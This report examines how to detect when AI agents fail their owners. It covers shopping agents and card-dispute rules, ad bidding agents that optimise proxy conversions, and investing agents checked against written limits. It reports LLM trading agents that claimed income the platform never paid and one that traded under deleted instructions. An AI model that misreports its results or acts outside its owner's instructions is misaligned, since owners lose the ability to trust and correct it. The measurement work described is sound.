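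No row covers a purchase that an agent made because it misunderstood the household. *Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute* (2026), published in The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes this kind of dispute. Nobody stole the card, the merchant may have done nothing wrong and the agent may have acted as authorized, but the customer didn't want the result.

The household therefore has to pick the nearest category, which already covers many other problems. According to RapidCents, a payments company, Visa's code 10.4 can cover stolen cards, hijacked accounts, purchases by a family member, shop names that the customer doesn't recognize and false claims by people who did make the purchase. Its Mastercard counterpart, 4837, accounted for 41% of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024, according to Elavon's *Mastercard transactions chargeback reason codes*. If agent errors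 were a small part of that total, even a doubling of them might go unnoticed.

As of early December 2026, neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have a public dispute code for purchases by agents. Visa added rules for agent payments on April 18 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that these rules require identity checks and a token issued for the purpose, and found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. But according to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*, Visa still handles online purchases that cardholders deny making under the same dispute condition as before, and Mastercard's May guide has no agent code either.

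The networks' October updates don't seem to have changed this. *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a list of upcoming changes from the card processor Marqeta, includes new Mastercard values for identifying digital commerce programs, but the summary doesn't mention agents or disputes. None of the changes in PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* concerns agent purchases.

A payment can be marked as made by an agent even if the dispute code doesn't show it. When an agent pays with a token issued specially for it, the network could match that token with later disputes and calculate a dispute rate for each agent. This would miss an agent that types the household's ordinary card number into a checkout page, since the bank would see a normal online purchase.

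### Credit cards, debit cards and an agent's authority

The household's choice of card also affects whether its complaint counts as a valid dispute. In the United States, debit card payments fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it. Regulation E protects consumers from unauthorized transfers, meaning those that someone else initiates without actual authority. But the household did give the agent authority to pay. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the law presumes a transfer is authorized if the consumer supplied the credentials, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The consumer generally remains responsible until they tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

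The presumption makes some sense when a person lends a card to a friend, because the bank can check the card details but cannot know what the two agreed. It leaves a gap when the card user is software. In FBT Gibbons's example, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Under current interpretations the payment may well count as authorized, and no regulator has directly addressed the problem.

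Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z. A payment counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority depends on how the arrangement looks to others. Goodwin thinks this broad standard arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But Regulation Z lets a cardholder dispute goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The household might use this ground for detergent it sent back unopened, but it would have a much weaker case for overpriced coffee it drank.

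Caps on a customer's losses do little to help because they apply only to unauthorized payments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* puts them at typically $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. A bank may still file a debit card dispute under the card network's own rules, which are separate from Regulation E.

These differences distort the data. Two equally careless agents could have different dispute rates because more of one agent's users pay by credit card. Goodwin also expects some customers who simply dislike an agent's choice to say that the goods were not as agreed, because the law recognizes that ground. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, warns merchants about false claims that "my agent went rogue" but doesn't estimate how common they are. Suresh leads work on agent purchases at Worldpay, a payment processor that sells tools for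 detecting agents.

The shop usually bears the cost of a disputed purchase. The bank reimburses the customer first, then recovers the money from the shop through the chargeback unless the shop can show that the customer authorized the purchase. A signed mandate may help the shop show this. The agent's company may lose nothing and may never learn of the dispute. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear such losses. Bearing them would also give providers a reason to collect data on disputes.

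British and EU rules on *strong customer authentication* require more proof of consent when a payment is made. The payer must generally supply two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that agents make it unclear whether the check should cover the consumer's identity or the authority they delegated. In a European trial of agent payments, Visa tied each purchase to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. This evidence should help a bank distinguish card theft from agent errors, but it has the same limits as a signed mandate.

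One European dispute category comes closer to covering overpayment than anything in the American rules. Valitor's *MasterCard*, a payment processor's guide, lists being billed "an unreasonable amount" as a ground for dispute under Mastercard code 4834, but only for payments within the European Economic Area. It is unclear whether this ground would cover a purchase by an agent that saw the exact price and accepted it.

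### American Express's protection for agent errors

A proposal from American Express would separate agent errors from other disputes. On April 14, 2026, it announced tools for companies that build shopping agents and promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. When Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, asked about the cost, head of global innovation Luke Gebb answered that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more transactions to the company's network.

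The conditions appear in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, in terms that date from the spring of 2026:

- The card must be an American credit card issued by the company, and the agent must be registered and use its developer tools.
- The agent must have sent the company a purchase intent that the customer authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The customer must first start a return with the shop, where that is possible.

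An eligible customer would get back the full price and other reasonable charges caused directly by the error. The household could probably claim for the scented detergent if its authenticated intent specified "unscented" and the shop refused the return. Claims may fail, however, if the intent was subjective. The terms give "best" and "really nice" as examples, and "good coffee, nothing too expensive" would have the same problem. A $25 bag bought under a $30 limit would not deviate from the recorded intent.

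It is unclear whether the protection is live. The terms describe it as a future benefit and say a list of registered agents is coming soon. On November 12, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* called American Express the only credit card provider currently offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. The article doesn't describe a paid claim or say when coverage began, so it could be repeating the April promise.

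If the program does operate, its claims would be better data than chargebacks in one respect, because each would pair a purchase with the customer's recorded intent and a reviewer's decision on whether the two matched. The claims would still be a filtered sample, since vague requests and small losses would rarely produce one.

### From unwanted purchases to disputes

An unwanted purchase becomes a dispute only if it passes through several filters. Let u be the share of purchases that owners would not have wanted, n the share of those that they notice, c the share of noticed ones that they think worth contesting, and b the share of contested ones that they take to the bank. The share of all purchases that become disputes is then

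d = u × n × c × b.

With illustrative values of 4%, 50%, 30% and 20%, this gives

d = 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

If owners did not want 400 out of 10,000 purchases, noticed 200 of those, contested 60 and took 12 to the bank, each bank dispute would represent about 33 unwanted purchases. Nobody could calculate that figure from the disputes alone. The other 48 contested purchases might appear in shops' returns or in complaints to the agent's company.

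For the household with 500 purchases a year, these values mean an average of 20 unwanted purchases and 0.6 disputes. If purchases are independent, the household has a 55% chance of filing no disputes all year. A clean dispute record is therefore almost no evidence that one household's agent is following its owners' intent.

Across many households, the total is more informative, but a change in it can have several causes:

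| Situation | Unwanted | Noticed | Contested | Taken to the bank | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.12% |
| Better agents | 2% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.06% |
| Less attentive owners | 4% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 0.06% |
| Shops refund more readily | 4% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.06% |
| Worse agents, far less attentive owners | 6% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 0.07% |

In the last row, disputes fall by 40% while unwanted purchases rise by half. This is a realistic worry because a main reason to use an agent is to spend less time checking purchases, and people who come to trust their agents may stop opening receipts.

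The payment method can have the same effect. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. x402 has no chargeback mechanism. If agents moved half their purchases from cards to x402, card disputes as a share of all purchases would fall by about half, even if the agents' purchases were no better.

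Fraud and false claims also add to the count. Suppose they produce disputes on another 0.20% of purchases, for a total of 0.32%. If agents then made half as many errors, the total would fall to 0.26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 126,000 purchases before the improvement and as many after it. A card network or large retailer has that many, but a household would need about 250 years of purchases for each period. Even with enough purchases, a change in fraud could produce the same fall.

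These rates would not trigger the networks' existing alerts. For most merchants, the threshold for Visa's monitoring ratio is now 1.5%, according to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software. This is more than twelve times the 0.12% in the model. The ratio combines fraud reports with disputes, as PayPal's update explains, so a merchant that crossed the threshold would still have to find out why.

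### Why small overpayments almost never appear

The illustrative shares are averages. A wrong television would pass through most of the filters, while the household whose prices rise by ten cents a week overpays by only $5 on a typical purchase even in week 50. Suppose it would regard all 400 purchases that cost more than 5% above the going price as unwanted. If it noticed one in fifty, contested one in twenty of those and took one in twenty of the contested ones to the bank, the expected number of disputes for the year would be

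400 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.02.

Fifty such households would together overpay by $63,750 and file about one dispute. The bank would probably reject it, because the shop charged its advertised price for the goods it had described.

Time limits would exclude many of the purchases anyway. Cardholders usually have 120 days (about 17 weeks) to file a Visa dispute. A household that discovered the problem at the end of week 50 would be too late to dispute purchases from roughly the first 33 weeks, which account for $561 of its $1,275 overpayment.

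Returns are a more sensitive signal than chargebacks for wrong items, since they take less effort and need no legal ground. They are nearly as weak as chargebacks for slow price increases. People seldom return groceries, and a household that doesn't know the coffee is $5 cheaper elsewhere has no reason to send it back.

### What the public figures leave out

No good public data exist on how often owners return or dispute what agents buy. The available totals don't separate agents' purchases from other purchases. For example, in a press release about new dispute tools, Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. The number of card payments also changed over those years, so the increase doesn't show whether disputes became more common per purchase.

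There may have been few agent purchases to measure until recently. Gebb told Kubinec in April that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as transactions. By July, Visa was reporting live agent purchases at four European merchants, with more than 30 card issuers involved, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. A low dispute rate in such a program would be hard to generalize from, because early users and merchants are likely to watch each purchase unusually closely.

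Companies that sell chargeback services have issued warnings in the absence of a measured dispute rate. Chargebacks911, a dispute company, argues in Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* (2026) that the industry has built ways for agents to pay but has done almost nothing about disputes. The lack of agent codes supports part of that argument. But Chargebacks911 would profit from demand for dispute tools, and forecasts from such companies can't replace a measured rate.

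Payment companies already have some of what a useful measurement would need. Suresh proposes scoring each agent by its average order, return rate and chargeback rate, which a processor could do across many shops. Mastercard is also introducing an identifier that stays with a payment throughout its life, and PayPal's update gives December 1, 2026 as the deadline for compliance. The identifier could make it easier to connect a purchase with a later chargeback, but it doesn't show whether an agent was involved.

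To turn complaints into a measure of how well agents serve their owners, someone would have to combine:

- a marker on every agent purchase, including those without a dispute, that identifies the agent and its version
- the owner's request and the limits in force
- separate reasons for "the agent misunderstood me", "the price was too high" and "I never asked for this"
- returns, refunds, complaints and chargebacks for the same purchase, counted once
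- the product category and payment method, so that an agent that buys clothes on credit is not compared directly with one that buys groceries by debit card.

Even this would count only contested purchases. A survey could estimate the missing number, which is the share of uncontested purchases that owners would reject if they looked. In the model, owners leave 9,940 of 10,000 purchases uncontested, and 340 of those, or 3.4%, are unwanted. If a researcher asked owners to examine a random 400 of the uncontested purchases, they would find about 14 unwanted, and the estimated share would have a margin of error of roughly 1.8 percentage points either way.

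Repeating the survey each year, with a larger sample to detect modest changes, would show whether disputes fell because agents improved. The researcher would have to show people the going price next to what they paid, because otherwise most would approve the $25 coffee again.

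## Automated advertising bids that chase the wrong measure

When a bidding agent wastes money, the advertiser has nothing to return and no purchase to dispute. It mainly gets a report of *conversions*, the actions after an advertisement that it has told the system to count, such as submitted forms, installs or sales. The reported results can improve every month while the business does worse, because the agent is buying conversions that are worth little or because the report includes sales that would have happened without the advertisements.

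### How a bidding agent decides what to pay

Suppose an online language school tells its agent to get as many trial-lesson request forms filled in as it can for $10,000 a month, at an average cost of no more than $80 each. Google's *About Smart Bidding* describes this kind of goal and a variant in which the agent maximizes the total value of conversions (here, completed forms) instead of their number.

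This is a case of the earlier bidding problem, in which the agent wins as much predicted value as it can within a budget and a return limit. Here each auction j offers one click, and its value is qⱼ, the predicted probability that the click leads to a conversion. The return limit is T, the highest acceptable average cost per conversion.

Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, divide the agent's work into three tasks. It predicts qⱼ from past conversions, forecasts prices and competition, and sets the bids. If the winner of an auction pays the runner-up's bid, the best bid has a simple form, as Aggarwal and colleagues show:

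bⱼ = k qⱼ,

with the same multiplier k for every click. The agent raises k when it is beating its target and lowers k when it is missing it. If only the budget holds it back, k equals the cost of the most expensive conversion it buys.

The advertiser's goals therefore affect a bid mainly through qⱼ. If qⱼ is the probability of a completed form, the agent will bid more for a click from someone who habitually fills in forms than for one from a serious student. The target T is also a loose constraint because it limits only the average cost per form. An agent that has bought 100 forms at $40 each can buy another 100 at $120 each and still report an average of $80.

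Paes Leme and colleagues suggest that advertisers prefer giving agents conversion targets to asking them to maximize profit, partly because advertisers can check whether the targets were met. An advertiser knows how much it spent and how many conversions it got, but to verify that an agent had maximized profit, it would need to know the prices of all the clicks the agent passed over.

### Cheap forms and expensive students

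Serious prospects cost the school $80 per form, and 20% of them enroll, so each new student costs $400. Junk forms come from bots, people who enter false details and people who never meant to pay for lessons. They cost only $10 each, but 1% lead to an enrollment, so a student found this way costs $1,000. The agent spends the whole $10,000 and buys the cheapest forms first:

| Junk forms on offer | Forms bought | Cost per form | New students | Cost per student |
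|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | $80 | 25 | $400 |
| 100 | 212.5 | $47 | 23.5 | $426 |
| 400 | 475 | $21 | 19 | $526 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 | 10 | $1,000 |

The agent has solved its problem correctly in every row. Suppose each click costs $2, and 2.5% of clicks from serious prospects lead to a form, compared with 20% of junk clicks. To win the serious clicks, the agent needs a multiplier of k = $80, which means it will also bid up to $16 for a junk click.

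If the school counts enrollments instead of forms, the probabilities become 2.5% × 20% = 0.5% for a serious click and 20% × 1% = 0.2% for a junk one. The agent now needs k = $400 to win serious clicks, and at that multiplier it bids 80 cents for junk clicks that cost $2. It buys no junk clicks as long as enough serious prospects are available to use up the budget.

The agent would return to buying junk forms if it ran out of serious prospects. If only 100 serious forms were available, it would spend $8,000 on them and the other $2,000 on 200 junk forms, which bring in two students. A target of $450 per student would hardly help, since the agent could still spend $1,818 on junk before the average reached $450. If a student is worth $600 to the school before advertising costs, the school loses $400 on each student who comes from a junk form. An agent that maximized the expected worth of students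 minus the price of the clicks would bid at most $600 × 0.2% = $1.20 for a junk click, and would leave the rest of the budget unspent. Aggarwal and colleagues note that this objective requires advertisers to put a money value on each conversion, which many find difficult.

### How junk becomes training data

The supply of junk in the table is fixed, but a real agent can get better at finding it. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, explain how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, directs advertisements. If an advertiser wants people to like its page and only women do, a model trained on the likes will soon show the advertisement mostly to women. Junk forms train a model in the same way. Once 100 of the school's 212.5 forms are junk, they make up 47% of the successes that the model learns from, and at 400 junk forms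 the share is 84%. The model raises its predictions for the websites and hours that produced the junk, so the agent bids more there and more junk arrives. Each round moves the school down the table while its reported cost per form falls, which may persuade the school to raise the budget.

Google's advice is consistent with this account. *Performance Max best practices for lead generation* covers Google's most automated type of campaign, which sets bids, chooses audiences and combines text and images across Search, YouTube, Gmail and other services. It warns that the AI is only as good as its inputs and that conversion data control the output. According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, Google's filters run after an ad appears, so they can save the advertiser from paying for a bot's click but can't stop the bot from reaching the form. Google also can't track what visitors do after they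 click, and some false details come from real people.

No one appears to have published an independent measurement of the loop's speed or size, so it is unclear how far real campaigns drift this way. Laura Schiele, who manages advertising at an agency, writes in Search Engine Land's *How to reduce low-quality leads from Performance Max campaigns* that these campaigns, left alone, excel at finding the worst prospects available. This is a practitioner's opinion given without figures, and her firm sells the remedy.

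The school could easily notice the problem by tracking the share of forms that lead to enrollment, which drops from 20% to 11%, and then to 4%. The fall from 25 students to 23.5 is harder to notice because it is well within ordinary monthly variation. The school could also phone the people behind 20 randomly chosen forms. If 47% of all forms were junk, the chance of finding no junk among the 20 would be about three in a million.

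### Feeding sales results back

To fix the loop, the school has to tell the agent which forms led to enrollments. Google's *Best practices for generating high-quality leads* recommends bidding toward "qualified" or "converted" leads, or toward their value if the advertiser can estimate it. It also says that the chosen action should have happened at least 15 times in the past 30 days, ideally within a week of the click, and that the advertiser should upload results daily if possible.

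With 25 new students a month, the school qualifies. A school with half the budget would have 12 or 13, which is too few, and a firm that takes three months to close a sale would fail the one-week test whatever its size. Such firms have to count something earlier, such as a salesperson's judgment that a prospect is promising, which is a new proxy metric that can be wrong in its own way. Many campaigns have too few conversions. Meta recommends at least 50 a week for campaigns of this type, and 63% of the campaigns that Wernerfelt and colleagues first recruited were on course to fall short.

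Google has been developing a partial solution called journey-aware bidding. According to PPC Land's *Google targets hidden conversions with new bidding and budgeting tools*, the system uses phone calls, forms and newsletter signups to improve its predictions but does not try to maximize any of them.

Wernerfelt and colleagues measured how much the choice of conversion matters. For a week in the fall of 2021, they experimented on 70,909 live campaigns whose owners wanted purchases. In each campaign, they directed 5% of the audience and budget toward people likely to buy and another 5% toward people likely to click. They withheld the advertisement from a random tenth of each group to count *incremental* customers, those who bought because of the advertisement.

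At the median, an incremental customer cost $38.16 when the system optimized for purchases and $49.93 when it optimized for clicks, a rise of 31%. About 90% of campaigns did worse with clicks, and small advertisers lost the most. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta. The click version used a simpler prediction model than Meta's usual one, which may explain a small part of the gap. The experiment is also good evidence for automated bidding. The advertisements were the same and software chose the audience in both groups, so a better measure was enough to bring in more customers for the same money.

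### Sales that would have happened anyway

Counting purchases does not solve the second problem, because some shoppers would have bought without seeing the advertisement. Suppose one shopper has a 30% chance of buying after seeing an advertisement and a 29% chance without it, while another has a 5% chance with it and a 1% chance without. An agent that bids in proportion to the probability of a purchase will bid six times as much for the first shopper, although the advertisement has four times as much effect on the second. Wernerfelt and colleagues acknowledge that aiming for purchases doesn't guarantee that the advertising causes additional ones.

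The best-known evidence comes from eBay, the online marketplace. In 2012 it was bidding on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, using algorithms that updated daily. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports the effects of stopping some of these bids. All three researchers worked at eBay's research laboratory at some point during the study.

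They began with searches that included the company's name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012, eBay stopped paying for advertisements for these searches on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept paying on Google. People clicked on eBay's free link instead, so eBay kept 99.5% of the clicks. A later test that stopped such advertisements in eight of Germany's 16 states found no measurable effect on sales.

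For all other keywords, the researchers used Google's geographic targeting to turn off the advertisements in 68 of 210 American regions for 60 days. They chose regions whose past sales had risen and fallen with those of a comparison group. In the regions without advertisements, the sales that eBay credited to Google advertisements fell by more than 72%, but total sales hardly changed. The researchers estimated that the advertisements raised sales by 0.66%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

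They converted this into a return on investment using public estimates of eBay's American revenue (R = $2,881 million) and its spending on search advertisements (S = $51 million). If β is the proportional increase in sales, the return is

β/(1 + β) × R/S − 1 = 0.0065 × 56.5 − 1 ≈ −63%.

Each dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents. To break even, the ads would have needed to raise sales by about 1.8%, which was just outside the margin of error. A conventional analysis of the same company's data, which related sales to spending without an experiment, gave a return of more than 4,000%, or more than 1,400% after adjusting for region and date.

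The advertisements brought in new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. But eBay paid for every click, and most of the money went on frequent buyers who would have come anyway. Even a count of extra clicks would have misled the company, because sales recovered even though many of the clicks it lost on these general searches never came back.

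The results cover short-term sales at a company that most Americans already knew, and an unknown school might get much more from the same advertisements. But smaller brands have found similar waste in advertising on searches for their own names. The baby-mattress company Newton Baby stopped buying ads on Google searches for its name after a test by Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments. The savings came to 20 times Haus's fees, an executive says in AdExchanger's *How Incrementality Tests Helped Newton Baby Ditch Branded Search*. In Haus's tests of Performance Max, leaving out searches for the brand's name lowered the cost of acquiring a customer every time, by 19% to 60%, according to PPC Land's *Haus analysis reveals insights on brand terms in Google Performance Max*. In half the tests, though, including those searches brought in more incremental revenue.

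### Uber's $100 million cut

In 2017, Uber was spending nearly $150 million a year on digital advertisements to attract riders. Activists kept pointing out its advertisements on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, and the chief executive kept complaining to Kevin Frisch, the head of performance marketing, who thought he had canceled them. To make sure they stopped, Frisch cut off every advertising network that might deal with the site. These networks accounted for about 10% of the spending, but the number of new riders did not fall. Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* summarizes the account Frisch later gave on a podcast.

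Frisch's team then examined the log files and found apps with perhaps a thousand monthly users that had supposedly produced many thousands of installs. Uber eventually turned off about $100 million of annual spending and saw almost no change in installs. Riders it had attributed to advertisements now showed up as coming on their own.

Uber had already taken the precaution the language school needs. It paid only when a new rider took a first trip, so the conversions were real customers. The fraud was in who got credit for them. An app that claimed to save battery power could detect that someone was looking for Uber in the app store and generate a fake click just before the download, which earned the network about $20. Better conversion data would not have exposed this, because the data were already accurate except about what had led each customer to download Uber.

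Frisch's account is weaker evidence than eBay's experiments. Uber had no comparison group, a boycott was affecting its business at the time, and the company and its advertising agency sued each other over the matter. Still, it is hard to explain why cutting two-thirds of the spending had so little effect if most of it had been working. As with some runaway pricing and trading software, the discovery was accidental. It began with complaints about where the advertisements appeared.

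### Recent tests of automated campaigns

The gap between credited and incremental customers is still large at some companies. TikTok compared the new users that its records credited to its own paid advertising with the results of 18 rounds of randomized tests in up to eight markets. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, define the share of credited users who would have come anyway as

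C = 1 − L/A,

where A is the number credited to advertising and L is the number that the experiment shows it caused. In the eight comparisons they publish in detail, the credited number was 179% to 334% too high, so C was between 64% and 77%.

TikTok could not run experiments everywhere all the time, so it trained a model on the experiments it had run and used it to correct the daily figures. In eight comparisons, the corrected figures were within 10% of the experimental ones. After teams moved money in response, the overall share of users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points, but there was no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

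Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, took a similar approach with 2,226 experiments on Meta. The usual method, which credits the last advertisement a customer clicked within seven days, explained 19% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar, while a model trained on other experiments explained 88%. The two methods differed less in the decisions they led to. The usual method led to a different choice from the experiment in 12% to 20% of campaigns, compared with 8% to 12% for the model.

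Unlike these studies, Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025) compares automated campaigns with manual ones, using tests that its clients ran from the start of 2024. Meta's Advantage+ campaigns automate the budget, the audience and the choice of advertisements. By Meta's own figures, they earned 2.4% more per dollar than manual campaigns. In head-to-head experiments, however, their incremental return was 12% lower on average, so an advertiser relying on Meta's figures would, on average, have chosen the less effective type of campaign.

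Olivia Kory, Haus's chief strategy officer, suggested in AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)* that automation may fall behind because the system is so good at finding buyers that it finds people who were already going to buy. Advantage+ was 9% ahead halfway through the experiments and fell behind later, which fits this explanation, but the tests don't establish the cause. Haus sells such tests. Its average client in the study spent $14 million a year on Meta, so the figures may not apply to a small school. Automation still did better for 42% of brands, and its early results could make it the better choice for a short sale.

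### What it costs to find out

| Method | Finds junk conversions | Finds sales that would have happened anyway | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed sales results back | Yes | No | Keeping good records; having enough sales |
| Turn advertisements off in some regions | Yes, if the test counts sales | Yes | Lost sales; months of waiting |
| Turn advertisements off everywhere | Roughly | Roughly | Lost sales; no comparison group |

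Turning advertisements off everywhere is the simplest test, but other changes can distort the result. When eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name, clicks appeared to fall by 5.6% in a before-and-after comparison. Using Google traffic to adjust for the season reduced the estimated loss to 0.5%.

A regional hold-out deals with this by comparing sales in regions with and without advertisements over the same weeks, and it doesn't depend on anyone's system for assigning credit. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that the test works even if customers see an advertisement in one place and buy in another, because it compares total sales. Advertisers won't test every campaign this way because the tests require engineering work and lead to lost sales.

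The direct costs of running experiments have fallen. In 2025, Google said that one that might once have required over $100,000 of advertising could now be done for $5,000. Google's *Set up Uplift experiments for Performance Max* explains how to measure what Performance Max adds to an advertiser's other campaigns. An owner who would rather not rely on the platform's own test can use GeoX, Google's free tool for regional experiments on any advertising platform, and judge the result by its own sales records.

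A low minimum spend doesn't guarantee a clear answer, though. Suppose the language school gains 100 students a month, 25 of them because of its advertisements, and turns them off in half its regions. Those regions would bring in 37.5 students a month on average, compared with 50 in the others. The standard error of the difference is at least √(50 + 37.5) ≈ 9.4 students, so a one-month gap of 12.5 could easily be due to chance. The school would need about four and a half months to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

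If the advertisements work as assumed, the school would lose 12.5 students a month during the test, worth $7,500, and save $5,000 a month in advertising, for a net cost of about $11,000 over the whole test. If they do nothing, the school would save about $22,000 during the test and $10,000 a month afterward by stopping them.

A single test measures the return only for the period it covers, so detecting drift requires repeating the test or always keeping advertisements out of a few regions. Between tests, the school could set a statistical alarm on its cost per student. The alarm would catch an increase in junk but could miss a growing share of students who would have enrolled anyway.

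Results can also go out of date quickly. Meta now lets advertisers direct its system toward incremental conversions instead of all conversions, which directly addresses the second problem. In Haus's tests, this setting earned 0.80 times the incremental return of the standard one from July 2024 to June 2025, and 1.26 times over the following year (*Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?*, 2026). Part of the change came from a different mix of brands, and the earlier figure was too uncertain to rule out equal returns. But an advertiser that tried the setting in 2024, rejected it and never tested again may now be using the worse setting.

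## Checking an investing agent against its stated goals

An investing agent's dollar returns can mislead its owner, just as advertising metrics can mislead an advertiser. Someone who asks for a cautious portfolio wants limited risk as well as profit, and a high return can come from the risks the owner refused. A poor strategy can also make money for years by luck.

### How long profit and loss takes to expose a bad strategy

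Suppose an owner gives an agent $50,000 and compares its yearly return with that of a benchmark, such as a fixed mix of index funds. The agent's strategy is worse by δ = 2% a year on average, or $1,000. Luck also moves the difference up or down, with a standard deviation of σ = 10% a year, or $5,000. After T years, the shortfall measured against the noise is

t = δ√T / σ.

Statisticians usually want t to reach about 1.96 before they rule out chance, which here takes (1.96 × 10/2)² ≈ 96 years. After that long, the owner would still have only a 50% chance of detecting the shortfall, and an 80% chance would take 196 years. After five years, the agent would still have about a one-in-three chance of being ahead of the benchmark. Checking the balance every day doesn't help, because the average return over a period depends only on the starting and ending balances.

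A closer benchmark lets the owner detect a shortfall sooner. If the agent's job is to copy a mix of index funds, and luck makes its return differ from the mix's by only 1% a year, the owner has an 80% chance of detecting the same shortfall within two years.

Noise is as much of a problem in tests of language-model traders. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two platforms that their company, DX Research Group, built for such agents. Identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart. In one pair of set-ups that were identical except for a 15-minute difference in schedule, one lost $88 and the other made $21.

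The same caution applies to Alpha Arena, a contest in which the company Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency for just over two weeks in the autumn of 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max down to $4,126 for GPT-5. Together the six lost about 30% of their money. One account per model over such a short period can't establish which model trades best, but GPT-5 clearly took large risks to lose more than half its money in that time. Those risks didn't violate the wishes of a cautious owner, because there wasn't one. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 wanted to know if a model could trade with minimal guidance.

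### Comparing holdings with written limits

The most direct check compares what the account holds with what the owner wrote down. Suppose the owner of the $50,000 account asked for 60% bonds and 40% shares, give or take five percentage points, with no technology shares and no borrowed money. A program can download the holdings from the broker each day and check them against every limit. It should use the broker's records rather than the agent's reports, because Barton and colleagues found agents claiming income from payments that the trading platform never made.

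Price changes alone can push an account over a limit. If shares rise by 25% while bonds stay flat, the owner's $20,000 of shares becomes $25,000 in an account of $55,000, or 45.5%, which is over the limit. To separate price changes from other causes, the program can value last month's holdings at today's prices and compare the result with the current holdings. Any difference comes from the agent's trades or from money moving in or out. The program also has to check what each fund holds, since an agent could buy technology shares through a fund whose name doesn't reveal them.

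Fixed limits can miss a change in risk. On DX Research Group's second platform, agents traded with *leverage*, which multiplies gains and losses. At five times leverage, a 1% fall in price loses 5% of the money staked. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by volatility, meaning how much the market had been moving beforehand. Prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the least, yet median leverage was five in every group. The share of positions the platform forcibly closed because losses had used up the stake rose from 0.7% in the least volatile group to 4.3% in the most. Unlike a limit on leverage multiplied by recent volatility, a limit of five times leverage would have allowed the typical position in all six groups. Most of these accounts held play money at live prices, and the simulation closed losing positions later than the real exchange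 would have, so real accounts would probably have had more forced closures.

Comparing trades with the current instructions can also reveal that an agent is following old ones. One agent on the platform opened 31 of its 32 positions under deleted strategy text, and still cited that text three weeks later. Its profit or loss would not have revealed this.

### Inferring a portfolio's style from its returns

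An owner who can't see the holdings, or can't make sense of them, can work backward from the returns. Sharpe (1992), in *Asset Allocation*, developed a method for human fund managers called *style analysis*. It looks for the mix of standard asset classes, such as government bonds or small companies' shares, that best imitates the portfolio. If Rₜ is the portfolio's return in month t and Fᵢₜ is the return on asset class i, then

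Rₜ = w₁F₁ₜ + w₂F₂ₜ + … + wₙFₙₜ + eₜ,

where a computer chooses the weights w to minimize the variance of the unexplained part e, subject to

wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σwᵢ = 1.

When Sharpe fitted a Vanguard share fund without the restrictions, the best mix contained 110% value stocks (shares that are cheap relative to a company's accounts) and −70% medium-term government bonds, which made no sense for a fund that held only shares. With the restrictions, the best mix was about 70% value stocks and 30% small-company stocks, and it still explained 92% of the monthly variation in the fund's returns, compared with 95% without them.

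For the cautious account, three asset classes are enough. These invented returns are in percent:

| Month | Bonds | Other shares | Technology shares | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| February | 1.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 0.2 |
| March | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| October | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| November | 0.5 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −3.1 |
| December | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

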